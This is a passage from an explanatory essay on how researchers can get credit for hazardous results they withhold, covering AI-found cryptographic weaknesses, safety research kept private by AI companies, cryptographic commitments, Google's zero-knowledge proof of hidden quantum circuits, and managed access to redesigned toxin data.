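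CIRG has little power over the companies it advises. It could assess the lattice results before publication because Anthropic chose to share them. Otto found no explanation on CIRG's website of how it chooses incidents, how it publishes its findings, or whether it has formal authority. CERT/CC, by contrast, publishes software flaws on a standard timeline even if a vendor objects. The joint statement on current cryptography does not mention CIRG.

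Reviewing secret results could also hurt the members' careers. A cryptographer who has read an unpublished attack may find it hard to publish related work without others suspecting that she borrowed from it. CIRG has not said how it would handle this.

### Can outsiders trust a result they can't check?

Only a small group of people can check the withheld weaknesses. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid, but it had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. Martin reports that the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, referred questions about the discoverers and the secrecy to the NSA. A second government's confirmation is reassuring, though the public can't tell how much of the mathematics British experts checked themselves.

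The first official warnings were also confusing. On 2 December the NSA and two other US agencies said the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat, while a separate NSA notice called them "a significant threat". The Rupture Brief's newsletter article *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that conflicting warnings unsettled markets before the companies and officials coordinated statements to calm people. Both warnings could be true if the weaknesses are serious but difficult to exploit, though readers could not confirm that.

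The companies can reply that most organisations should switch to the new standards whichever algorithm is weak. Naming the algorithm would also tell attackers where to look. This is a good answer for a bank that can switch within a year or two. It is less helpful to someone who has to decide which of several old systems to replace first, or to Bitcoin users, whose transactions depend on a kind of mathematics that the statement neither includes nor rules out.

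The companies are moving their systems years ahead of the federal deadlines, which costs money and is some indirect evidence that they don't consider the weaknesses trivial. But a technology company can switch more easily than a government, so its timetable is a poor measure of how urgent the danger is for everyone else. A more direct check may be possible without publishing the method, as Google showed with some quantum circuits it withheld.

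Outside checking would also protect the companies from errors in their own results. Mythos took a week to find an attack on a shortened version of AES, a very widely used cipher, but two Anthropic researchers, who were not experts in cryptography, then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The attack on HAWK was easier to check because the researchers could run it and see that it worked, and HAWK's designers helped verify it, according to The Hacker News (2026). A company that limits a result to a few staff may have trouble finding someone who can spot an error.

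### Hoarding safety research

A company that is used to secrecy may also withhold research that would make other companies' models safer. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay from a forum on AI safety, calls this "safety hoarding" when the reason is commercial. A company might want customers to see it as the only safe choice, or to be ready before its rivals if laws become stricter. It might also withhold a safety method that works but costs too much to use, because publishing it would invite questions about why the company had not adopted it.

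The evidence comes mostly from individual recollections, and the accounts differ. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in 2025 that most of the company's safety work was unpublished. Leo Gao, who worked there, said it published most of its research on risks to human survival, but added that he might be better than most at ignoring pressure. Steven Adler, another former employee, said he had met resistance to publishing work that drew attention to such risks. A former policy researcher said it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. Two Anthropic researchers said their company generally allowed publication, although staff weighed the benefits against the effort.

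These accounts are too few to show how common hoarding is. The essay suggests that ordinary reasons probably explain most unpublished safety research. Writing a good paper takes time, and many useful improvements are too small or too technical for one. Some safety research is also dual-use, since a method for understanding a model may help someone make it more powerful. The case for withholding is even clearer for details of how to bypass a public model's safeguards.

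But a company can give any of these reasons when its real concern is competition. Sharing the results privately with other developers would help show whether the stated reason is the real one. In March 2025 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and new capabilities of concern. The essay notes that the public description of the agreement does not appear to cover methods for reducing those dangers, and it is unclear how binding the agreement is. The essay also suggests letting outside auditors read all of a company's safety research under a confidentiality agreement, so that they could judge whether the company had a good reason for withholding any of it.

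### Who ends up with the knowledge

The Rupture Brief objects that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming the private property of two AI companies and the officials they consult. The agencies consulted include the NSA, which protects American systems but also intercepts foreign communications. The NSA may therefore have a use for the weaknesses it is helping to keep secret, which is a reason to involve independent experts in deciding how long to keep them secret.

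Anthropic and OpenAI are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These should make it harder for criminals to find the same weaknesses. Academic cryptographers would also lose this help unless the companies make exceptions for them, and would then depend on company researchers to find out which systems are safe.

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, supports caution about disclosure but opposes slowing research. In her *Fortune* article *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (4 December 2026), she argued that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries, and warned against assuming that a few AI laboratories could contain mathematical discoveries. She co-founded a company that sells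 encryption products, so she has a financial interest in public confidence in cryptography, though many of her colleagues who have no such interest also value open testing.

The companies cited her argument the next day to explain why they test their models on cryptography. The argument supports looking for weaknesses, but it also implies that withholding the methods will work only temporarily. Two companies had found such weaknesses separately in recent months, so a third could probably do the same. The companies can answer that even a short delay is valuable if defenders use it to replace vulnerable systems. That answer becomes weaker the longer the replacement takes, and nobody has published an estimate of how soon others will catch up.

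### What can staff show a later employer?

Anthropic and OpenAI received worldwide attention for their discoveries without revealing a method, but their joint statement doesn't name the researchers or give the dates that would show which company was first. Each company's copy of the statement lists that company first. The researchers can't publicly claim priority, however well their employers reward them.

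Some staff may look for recognition in other ways. Before the announcements, employees posted vague hints on social media about mathematical breakthroughs, according to The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts*. They may have wanted credit or simply been excited. Such hints don't reveal the method, but rivals and attackers can learn from them that there is something to find.

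The best-paid researchers owe much of their bargaining power to work they published. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the 2017 transformer paper, left Google DeepMind for OpenAI. Two days after his move was announced, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. Google had earlier paid more than $2 billion to bring in Shazeer and part of his start-up's team, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). A researcher whose best work stays secret would find it harder to become that well known outside her company.

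A researcher whose work is kept secret may still have a good reputation among people at other AI companies, because researchers change jobs often and talk to one another. A former OpenAI employee quoted in the essay on safety hoarding said that breakthroughs tended to "diffuse around informally". But this reputation depends on knowing the right people, and it can't spread far without weakening the secrecy around her work.

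Carlini had published widely when he left DeepMind and could choose between joining Anthropic and starting a nonprofit that several funders were interested in supporting. He also briefly considered applying to universities. A researcher who joined an AI company straight after her doctorate and spent three years on withheld results would have her salary, perhaps some valuable shares, and a reference from a manager who could not describe her work. Another AI company might hire her on that basis, but a university hiring committee would still ask to see her papers.

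## Can a researcher get credit without releasing the method to everyone?

A hiring committee could give a researcher some credit for a method it has never read if it had good reason to believe that the method works and that she came up with it first. Researchers have tried to provide such reasons by depositing a dated copy and keeping it closed, publishing a mathematical proof that a hidden method works, or showing the details only to vetted readers. The best-documented cases come from nuclear physics, quantum computing and DNA order screening, so they are indirect evidence about AI methods.

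### Sealed papers in wartime

After Szilard's attempt to delay fission papers failed in 1939, American physicists organised a stricter one. In 1940 Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin set up a committee to read uranium papers before journals printed them. If the committee thought a paper could help Germany build a bomb, the journal would record the date it received the paper and delay publication until the danger had passed.

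In May 1940, Princeton physicist Louis Turner sent *Physical Review* a letter suggesting that the common form of uranium could yield a new element that would undergo fission. Early in 1941, Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues at Berkeley reported that they had made element 94, now called plutonium. Turner and the Berkeley group agreed to delay publication, and the journal printed their letters in 1946 with the original dates of receipt. Five years later, Seaborg shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Edwin McMillan for discoveries about elements heavier than uranium.

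Seaborg needed more than the date to earn that prize. By 1946 nobody doubted that plutonium was real, because the United States had dropped a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki. Seaborg had also spent the wait in a senior job in the secret wartime programme, whose leaders could read his results. A young physicist outside the programme would have had nothing to show an employer for five years.

The French team whose paper had ended Szilard's scheme soon kept a result secret itself. On 30 October 1939, Frédéric Joliot, Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski left a sealed envelope with the Academy of Sciences in Paris, which had accepted such deposits for about two centuries. It described how a nuclear chain reaction might sustain itself in a material containing uranium. The Academy opened the envelope in 1948. By then Enrico Fermi's team had run the first reactor, in Chicago in December 1942, and most people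 credit Fermi. The envelope supports the smaller claim that the French team had worked out an approach three years earlier.

A sealed deposit can also stay closed too long to help the researcher. Wolfgang Doeblin, a mathematician serving in the French army, sent the Academy a paper on random processes in February 1940 and died that June. When the Academy opened it in 2000, mathematicians found that he had anticipated part of the work that made Kiyosi Itô famous, and they now credit him for it.

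### Commitments

A sealed envelope is only as trustworthy as the institution that keeps it. A cryptographic commitment gives a similar guarantee without a custodian. It is a short fingerprint of a text that can show the text existed by a certain date without revealing its contents.

Astronomers once used anagrams to claim credit for a discovery without revealing it. In 1610 Galileo announced a discovery about Saturn as a string of scrambled letters, which Johannes Kepler wrongly decoded as a claim that Mars had two moons. If the same letters can spell two different announcements, the author can choose between them later.

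The modern version uses a hash function, a procedure that turns a text of any length into a fingerprint of fixed length. The author computes

*c* = *H*(*m*, *r*)

Here *H* is the hash function, *m* is the text and *r* is a long random number. She publishes *c* and keeps *m* and *r* secret. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, *c* is 64 characters long however long the text is, and changing a single comma in *m* gives a completely different result. To open the commitment later, she publishes *m* and *r*. Anyone can then run the hash function on them and check whether the result is *c*.

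She can't swap in a different paper, because finding two texts with the same SHA-256 fingerprint would take about 2^128 attempts, far more than any computer could make. The random number *r* stops readers from working out the committed text by guessing. Suppose a cryptographer commits to the name of an algorithm she has broken, and there are only 50 plausible candidates. Without *r*, a reader could hash all 50 names and see which one matched. If *r* is 256 bits long, the reader would also have to guess which of 2^256 possible values she used.

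The date comes from wherever she posts the fingerprint, such as a preprint server. If *c* appeared on 1 March and she opens it in December, readers know that *m* existed by 1 March. They don't know whether *m* is correct, since any text can be fingerprinted, or whether she wrote it, since someone could commit to a stolen manuscript. She could also have posted fingerprints of twenty contradictory predictions and opened only the one that came true.

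An author can control how much she reveals by committing separately to the abstract, the method and the code, and opening the abstract first. Until she opens something, a commitment brings her almost no credit. If a rival publishes the method before she does, she can prove that she had it first, but readers will have learned it from the rival. Anthropic and OpenAI could use commitments to show that by a certain date they knew of the cryptographic weaknesses they have withheld, but outsiders would still have to trust that the attacks work.

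### Google's hidden quantum circuits

A zero-knowledge proof goes further, because it convinces others that a statement is true without revealing why. Google used one in March 2026 for a result about elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin and much internet traffic. A large enough quantum computer, which nobody has built, could break this cryptography with Shor's algorithm, known since 1994. How soon a quantum computer could break the cryptography depends partly on how efficiently someone can write the algorithm as a circuit, the list of basic operations the machine carries out.

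Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, announced two circuits that need far fewer resources than earlier ones. One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits (units of error-corrected quantum memory) and 90 million Toffoli gates (a resource-intensive basic operation), and the other needs at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. The team estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could run them in minutes, whereas the previous estimate was nearly twenty times as many qubits.

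Google's quantum researchers had published earlier attack circuits in full, but they withheld the new ones in case an attacker used them as a blueprint. They cited coordinated disclosure in software, where people who find a flaw often wait longer than usual to disclose it if it is hard to fix. They still wanted people to know how many computing resources an attack would need, because anyone who overestimates this may put off replacing vulnerable systems. Babbush and Neven (2026) add in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that the team consulted the US government. The researchers also worried that figures without evidence could damage confidence in cryptocurrencies, whose value depends on it.

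The proof covers point addition, the step that accounts for most of the cost of the attack. The team wrote a checking program, published it, and ran it on each secret circuit inside SP1, software that can prove a program ran correctly on an input nobody else has seen. The program did four things:

1. It computed the circuit's SHA-256 fingerprint and made it public, which committed the team to that exact circuit.
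2. It used the circuit's own contents to generate 9,024 random-looking test cases, so the team could not pick easy ones.
3. It simulated the circuit on every test case and compared the answers with the correct ones.
4. It counted the qubits and operations and checked them against the published limits.

If a circuit gave wrong answers for more than 1% of inputs, its chance of passing every test would be at most

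(1 − 0.01)^9024 ≈ 2^(−130)

The team could have altered a faulty circuit and tried again with fresh test cases, but the odds were so low that it would have needed an infeasible number of attempts. Shor's algorithm still usually works if the addition step fails on a small share of inputs, so the circuits don't have to be perfect.

Readers can then work out the cost of the whole attack from a published formula. If one point addition takes *A* Toffoli gates, the total is

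(*A* + 3 × 2^*w*) × (2*n*/*w* − 4)

where *n* is the length of the key in bits and *w* is the number of bits that the algorithm handles at a time. With *n* = 256 and *w* = 16, the algorithm needs 28 additions. The proof for the circuit with fewer qubits guarantees that *A* is at most 2.7 million, so the total is at most about 81 million, comfortably below the 90 million that Google announced.

Everything beyond point addition depends on ordinary argument. Symbolic Software's *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress*, an assessment by a cryptography consultancy, points out that the proof does not cover the complete attack or test whether anyone can build the hardware. The consultancy thought the formula reasonable and advised its clients to design new systems with post-quantum cryptography, but it was uneasy about the precedent. Outsiders can normally examine a published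 circuit, improve it or find a mistake in it, whereas a zero-knowledge proof lets them confirm only the statement its author chose to prove. A less scrupulous team could therefore prove a narrow claim and announce a broader one.

The fingerprints changed between versions of the paper, although the circuits stayed the same, because the team first hashed a processed form of each circuit and later hashed the original file. Readers can still check the old fingerprints against the old software. An author who relies on a commitment has to keep the exact file and a record of how she hashed it for as long as she may need to prove the date.

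### The forged proof

About two weeks after Google's announcement, the security researcher Keegan Ryan produced a proof that appeared to beat both of Google's circuits on every measure. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains that the proof relied on mistakes he had found in the checking program, and that he had no better circuit.

| | Google's circuit with fewer gates | Google's circuit with fewer qubits | Forged proof |
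|---|---|---|---|
| Logical qubits | 1,425 | 1,175 | 1,164 |
| Toffoli gates | 2,100,000 | 2,700,000 | 0 |
| All operations | 17,000,000 | 17,000,000 | 8,300,000 |

One mistake let Ryan write operations that the program carried out but did not count. His circuit really used almost six million Toffoli gates, more than twice as many as either of Google's circuits. Another mistake let him erase information in a way that no quantum computer could. Google's original software would have accepted the result, and nobody could have told from the proof alone that it was fake.

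The mathematics of the proof system was sound, and SP1 correctly proved that the checking program had accepted Ryan's input. The error was in the program, which should have rejected that input. Google fixed the program and issued new proofs, and Trail of Bits says the scientific claims were unaffected. Still, anyone who trusts a zero-knowledge proof also has to trust the code behind it. Few members of a hiring committee could judge that code, so the committee would depend on specialists, much as it now depends on reviewers.

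Ryan found the mistakes only because Google had published its simulator and clear instructions for making proofs. A researcher who withholds a method for safety can usually still publish the checking program, and she should expect little trust if she doesn't.

### The circuits reappear

On 1 June, two months after Google's announcement, André Schrottenloher of the French research institute Inria posted comparable circuits with their full design and code. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) reports that they use about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and 6.5% to 10% fewer Toffoli gates. Schrottenloher acknowledged Google's reasons for secrecy but followed the field's custom of making results fully reproducible.

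Others then improved substantially on Google's figures. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes an open contest in which more than 100 people, working with AI agents, tried to improve point addition. Each entry's score was its number of qubits multiplied by its average number of Toffoli gates, with lower scores being better. Google's best circuit would have scored about 2.99 billion. The best entry by 26 July scored 1.50 billion, and a later one scored 1.26 billion.

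The contest set a slightly easier task than Google's, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. But Long and colleagues adapted the July winner to the harder task, and that version still used fewer qubits and gates than either of Google's circuits. One of their co-authors, Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation, had also co-authored the Google paper. By November, *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026) cited a design that needed 24.9 to 28.2 million Toffoli gates for the entire attack, roughly a third of Google's totals, though some versions used more qubits.

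Secrecy therefore delayed a full public design by about two months, and nobody had a quantum computer that could have run it during that time. Craig Gidney, the Google researcher who had found the original improvement a year earlier, had not expected the secret to last. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) calls the proof a compromise, reached after he met resistance to publishing the details. The key idea was already partly public, because four months before the announcement he and his colleagues had published a way to multiply using fewer resources in a different quantum algorithm. Multiplication is also the most resource-intensive part of point addition, and Schrottenloher made the connection after reading the earlier papers.

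Gidney gives three reasons why he would expect such proofs to fail even without that clue:

- Announcing a secret attracts people to it. Quantum computing is a small field, and he thinks wide attention could multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred.
- Knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. He recalls George Dantzig, who as a student solved two open problems in statistics because he had mistaken them for homework.
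- The proof tells criminals or hostile governments whom to threaten. Gidney thinks it would be idiotic to publish one if quantum computers able to run the attack already existed.

He concluded that the method had negligible benefits and that researchers "should just publish openly". Two months earlier, Babbush and Neven had urged other teams to follow Google's example.

The first two objections describe what happened here quite well, and Connor Leahy's attempt to rebuild GPT-2 after OpenAI withheld it suggests that AI researchers respond to secrecy in the same way. The third is a worry for the future in the case of quantum attacks, but people could use a hazardous AI method immediately, so its inventor might need protection from the day of the announcement. However, Gidney is generalising from one secret that his own team had partly given away. A method unlike anything already published might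 stay secret much longer, and even two months would be useful if defenders needed only a few weeks to prepare.

Google got credit for the result. Schrottenloher presents Google's figures as the advance he set out to match, and Long and colleagues use them as the benchmark for their contest. Credit for methods went mostly to people who had explained theirs. Long and colleagues trace the basic design of their circuits to an earlier open paper by Tanuj Khattar, another member of the Google team, and his colleagues. Trail of Bits had predicted something like this in April, arguing that papers with clear, reproducible details usually attract the most citations.

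The proof also made coming second more rewarding. A team that publishes a result after a rival normally adds little, but Schrottenloher was the first to show how to build such a circuit, and Gidney publicly congratulated him for it. A researcher who proves that she has a hidden method in effect leaves the credit for explaining it to whoever rediscovers it, which gives rivals a career reason to publish the method.

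### Redesigned toxins and DNA orders

Managed access reveals more than a proof because approved readers can see the method. The clearest example is the Paraphrase Project, the protein-design study that led screening companies to update their software.

DNA suppliers screen orders by comparing them with known dangerous sequences. In October 2023, while preparing a case study for a workshop, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft asked whether freely available AI tools could rewrite a toxin so that it kept its shape but evaded this screening. They generated thousands of versions of the poison ricin on a computer. *Preventing the next bioweapon*, an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, reports that almost all of them passed. A White House biosecurity official read the first write-up of the work and told Horvitz that he probably should not distribute it.

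The team then borrowed its procedure from software security. Wittmann recalled on a Microsoft Research podcast that screening companies had a first fix within a week or two. The researchers kept the work confidential while they tested whether the fix also worked for other proteins. They chose 72 in total, 62 toxins and ten viral proteins. WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* reports more than 75,000 redesigned versions.

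Before the update, the screening tools' detection rates varied widely, and some tools flagged hardly any of the versions most likely to work. Afterwards, the tools flagged all but a small fraction of those versions. The researchers made none of the toxins, so they used computer predictions to judge which versions were likely to work. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, told WBHM that laboratory tests would be an important reality check but might break treaties against biological weapons. The results are therefore good evidence about the screening software but weaker evidence about how many dangerous orders it would have let through.

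In July 2024 the team told the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group with more than 40 members, about the weakness and the fix together. Telling competitors at the same time makes sense because flaws in these tools, unlike most software flaws, tend to affect several of them at once, as Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi explain in *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools*. A company told later would have kept filling orders that its competitors had learned to catch.

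### Getting the paper into *Science*

Protecting the DNA companies took less time than publishing the paper. Wittmann said the team wrote a first paper within a month and expanded it within two months, then spent a year and a half to nearly two years deciding what to include. Some of the officials and biosecurity experts they consulted wanted the team to share everything so that people could build defences, while others thought the details were too dangerous to share at all.

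The team posted a cautious preprint in December 2024, which established a public date for the work. According to The Tech, *Science* rejected the first version it received because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work. On the podcast, Horvitz said only that the reviewers asked for some of the sensitive details the team had withheld. By either account, a safety explanation alone was not enough to get the paper published in *Science*.

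The researchers offered approved readers the material they had withheld from the paper. *Science* accepted this arrangement and published the paper in October 2025. Horvitz's *When AI Meets Biology* (Microsoft Research, 2025) says that, to the authors' knowledge, this was the first time a leading scientific journal had formally endorsed such an arrangement. All 12 authors could list a paper in *Science*, so they seem to have lost very little credit. The botulinum researchers had also published while withholding a sequence, but they had no comparable way to let outsiders check it.

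The arrangement also let the authors tell the public more. Tessa Alexanian, a co-author, said the final paper contained a lot of information that the preprint had left out. The team had assessed how much each part of the material would help an attacker who already had the public tools. Much of it would add little, so they published it openly.

### How IBBIS decides who gets access

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Geneva non-profit, holds the restricted material. Alexanian is its technical lead. Applicants give their identity, affiliation and intended use of the material, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Approved applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality.

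The paper divides its material into three levels of sensitivity. The lowest contains the redesigned sequences, the next also shows whether the screening tools caught each one, and the highest contains the software. A researcher who only wants to test a new screening tool may not need the software that produced the sequences.

Alexanian said the committee presumes that a scientist with a recognisable institution and a good reason should get access. People without an institution can explain why they lack one. IBBIS tells rejected applicants its reasons and lets them reply. It can also release material to everyone once the danger has passed, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed.

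Microsoft pays for the programme through an endowment, a fund whose income is meant to support it indefinitely. Horvitz modelled the endowment on that of a long-running study of AI at Stanford University. Microsoft has not said how much it gave. Permanent funding addresses a weakness of managed access, since a university laboratory that promises to answer requests may lose its grant or its only knowledgeable member of staff. Most authors could not afford such an endowment, but Alexanian said IBBIS was already discussing similar arrangements with other researchers, and sharing one organisation should cost each of them less.

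IBBIS does not seem to have published how many people have applied, how many it approved, or how long they waited. Without those numbers, outsiders can't tell whether the committee is careful or merely slow. If few people have applied, that could also mean few scientists need the restricted material, which would suggest that withholding it hinders research very little.

The team used the system again for *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether the updated software could still recognise redesigned proteins when a customer ordered the DNA in short pieces. Two of the four tools did so reliably without further changes, even with very short pieces, and newer versions of the other two did better than before. The supporting data are again available only through IBBIS. The paper's 13 authors include all 12 from the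 first study, so it shows that the same researchers can keep publishing under this system, but not whether outsiders could use the material to challenge their results.

Managed access can't guarantee secrecy. A reader can break the confidentiality agreement, lose a laptop or describe the method to a student, and every approval adds to that risk. Managed access works best when, as in this case, the restricted part would save an attacker effort but isn't essential, because a leak would then do limited damage.

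### Restricting a narrow band of data

In February 2026, researchers from Johns Hopkins, Oxford, Stanford and other universities proposed applying managed access to data before anyone trains a model on it. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed the framework, which appeared as a policy article in *Science*. The framework would leave most biological data open and restrict only a narrow band, mainly data that link the genetics of viruses to traits such as how easily they spread or escape immunity.

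The proposal addresses a problem that AI developers can't solve alone. Some have chosen not to train biological models on data about viruses that infect people. But if the data are on the open web, anyone can download such a model and train it further on the omitted data. In one early test, researchers who did this improved a model's predictions about those viruses. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins, who co-wrote the proposal, told Axios that legitimate researchers should have access, but that nobody should post such data where "no one can track who downloads it".

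*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) compares the framework with a January report from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, which proposes similar controls on biological AI tools based on each tool's risk. Each plan partly depends on the other, because controls on a tool achieve little if someone can rebuild it from open data, and controls on data come too late for a model already trained on that data.

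Scientists who collect restricted data would lose some casual users and probably some citations. They would still have a paper about the data, and a register of approved users could show which later studies depended on their work, a record that open downloads don't provide. The framework would be harder on scientists outside well-known institutions, who would have to persuade a committee before they could begin. Under the framework, governments would reassess the restrictions regularly, which matters because a dataset can become less sensitive once defences improve, or more sensitive once models can learn more from it.

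### What these methods could do for an AI researcher

The doctoral student who finds a way to give a small, cheap model a dangerous skill could use any of these approaches, but each would help with a different part of her problem.

| Method | What she could show | Who could check it | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | That she had this exact text by a certain date | Anyone, once she opens it | Whether the method works |
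| Zero-knowledge proof | That a particular hidden model reached a certain score on a test | Anyone able to judge the checking program | How she trained the model, and whether the method works on others |
| Managed access | The whole method | Approved readers | Whether one of them will leak it |

A commitment takes almost no effort, so she could make one on the day she finishes. A zero-knowledge proof would be much harder to produce than Google's. Google's checking program had to simulate at most 17 million operations on each of 9,024 test cases, or about 150 billion operations, and even that took considerable computing power to prove. Training a language model takes vastly more arithmetic. She could more realistically prove something about the finished model, such as its score on a test. But her contribution is the training method, and a good score doesn't show that the method produced it,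 because she might have used a larger model's answers or trained on the test.

Announcing the score would also reveal to everyone that a small model can have the skill. Gidney's first two objections apply fully here, because many more people work on AI than on quantum circuits and they can test likely methods quickly.

Managed access would give a researcher the strongest claim to credit. A few experts could run her code and publicly confirm that it works, while she published a paper without the dangerous steps. She would need a journal or conference willing to accept the experts' confirmation, and someone to vet readers of the full method for years after she changed jobs. IBBIS does this vetting for biology. No comparable body seems to exist for hazardous AI training methods, and a student could not pay for one, as Microsoft did.

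## What could universities, funders and employers change?

Universities, funders and employers could set up the vetting that a student can't pay for, and they also control the jobs and grants that make publishing first so valuable. A sensible researcher would rely on an alternative to open publication only if it passed five tests:

1. Someone competent, other than the author, can verify the result.
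2. It counts with her next employer, who may never have heard of the scheme.
3. It works within weeks, because a rival may publish while she waits.
4. Students and foreign nationals can use it. People on temporary visas earn more than half of US doctorates in computer science, so a scheme for citizens with security clearances would exclude much of the field.
5. It is hard to abuse, whether by a researcher who exaggerates a weak result or by an institution that wants to bury an embarrassing one.

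None of the main proposals passes all five. The ratings below are judgements, not measurements.

| Proposal | Verifiable | Counts elsewhere | Quick | Open to students and foreigners | Hard to abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential review by vetted referees | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Narrative CVs | No | Little sign of it | Yes | Yes, but favours fluent writers | No |
| Funding for risk review and lost time | Partly | No | Yes | Yes, if the funder has no veto | Partly |
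| Prizes for defences | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Mostly |
| Prizes for withheld results | By the judges only | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
| Staff posts that don't depend on papers | By the employer | No | Yes, once they exist | Often not | Mostly |
| Review before a project starts | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Independent disclosure advisers | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Legal protection for reporting flaws | Not applicable | No | Yes | Partly | Mostly |

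### Secret work in a tenure case

US universities already rely on confidential letters from outside experts when they award tenure. For a withheld result, two or three referees could sign a confidentiality agreement, run the code on a secure machine, and report whether the method works, how new it is and how hard it was to find. The tenure committee would read their letters without seeing the method.

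Several universities have rules that would make it harder to give staff career credit for confidential research. Arizona State University's *Classified Research* (1986, last revised in March 2026) bars committees from considering government-classified research in decisions on appointments, tenure, promotion or merit pay. At the University of Alaska Fairbanks, Henrichs (2015) sent a colleague an email titled *question about confidential research products*, which advised leaving confidential work out of the tenure criteria because the existing rules required scholarship to take place in a public forum. Staff there could still do such work as part of their jobs.

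Montana State University's *Restricted Research Policy* (2020) is more generous. Restricted work can't support a case for tenure or promotion until the researcher is free to publish it, but it can count towards annual reviews and merit pay if reviewers have enough evidence of its extent and quality. Letters from vetted referees would provide such evidence, so a modest reform would be to extend this clause to tenure.

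Universities have good reasons for such rules. Arizona State regards teaching and research as inseparable, and a professor can't teach what she isn't allowed to discuss. A university that rewarded secret work would also attract more of it, including work that companies or governments want to hide for reasons unrelated to safety. But these rules mainly concern secrecy that outside sponsors demand. Arizona State explicitly permits restrictions that researchers impose on themselves out of professional ethics. A professor there could withhold a dangerous method without breaking the rule on classified research, although the rule doesn't require a committee to give her credit.

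A letter in one university's files doesn't help a researcher who applies somewhere else. She would need a signed statement she could show to anyone, giving the date, the general subject and the referees' judgement. She would also need it within weeks of the discovery, since a tenure decision may be five years away and a student has no tenure case.

Finding referees would be awkward because the people best able to judge a method are often working on something similar, and could be suspected of taking ideas from it. Before reading a secret paper, each referee could deposit a dated copy of any related unpublished work. If the referee later published on the subject, everyone could check what they had already known. This would also help members of bodies like the Cryptography Incident Review Group, who face the same suspicion.

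### Careers built on secret research

Defence institutions have rewarded secret research for decades, mostly in-house. In a 2005 instruction, the Department of the Navy told the Naval Postgraduate School to give equal emphasis in pay, promotion and tenure to teaching, contributions to knowledge, and the application of that knowledge to Navy and Marine Corps missions. A professor could therefore base part of a tenure case on work the Navy had used, presumably even if outsiders couldn't read it. The Navy issued a new version of its policies for the school in 2014, and a written rule is in any case weak evidence of how committees voted.

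National Intelligence University's *Faculty and Staff Handbook* (2024) describes an accredited US institution whose staff hold academic ranks and do research at the highest levels of classification. Everyone who works or studies there has at least a top-secret clearance, and all its degree students are US citizens. An academic career in secret research is possible under those conditions, but most AI doctoral students could not join.

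Classified mathematics better illustrates how secrecy affects individual careers. In 1970 James Ellis, at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, showed that two people could in principle exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. Clifford Cocks found a practical way to do it in 1973, soon after joining the agency, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974. American academics published equivalent methods in 1976 and 1977 and became famous. GCHQ revealed its work in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

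Cocks became the agency's chief mathematician, and the Royal Society elected him a fellow in 2015. But in 2002 the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, went to Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman for the method he had found first, even though his earlier discovery had been public knowledge for more than four years. Evidently, being known to have discovered a method first doesn't bring as much credit as publishing it.

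Don Coppersmith, a mathematician at IBM, lost less by keeping a result secret. By 1974 he and his colleagues knew of a powerful way to attack ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, and they withheld it after discussions with the US National Security Agency. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered and published it around 1990, and Coppersmith confirmed in 1994 that IBM had known about it. He had published plenty of other mathematics in the meantime. Keeping one result secret does much less harm to a researcher's career if she has other work to show, which is another reason withholding is hardest on students.

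These are all people whose employers understood what they had done and whose secrets eventually came out. We hear much less about scientists who wanted to leave and had nothing to put on an application. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson studied the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, in the 1980s and found that designers' reputations depended heavily on taking part in weapons tests and on word of mouth, which works better for people who stay than for people who leave.

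### Would better assessment help?

Some reformers want committees to stop counting papers. The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), published in 2013, asks institutions not to judge individuals by the impact factors of the journals they publish in. Members of the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA), founded in 2022, commit to relying mainly on expert judgement. A paper withheld as hazardous would matter less to a committee that didn't count papers, though neither initiative is about hazardous research.

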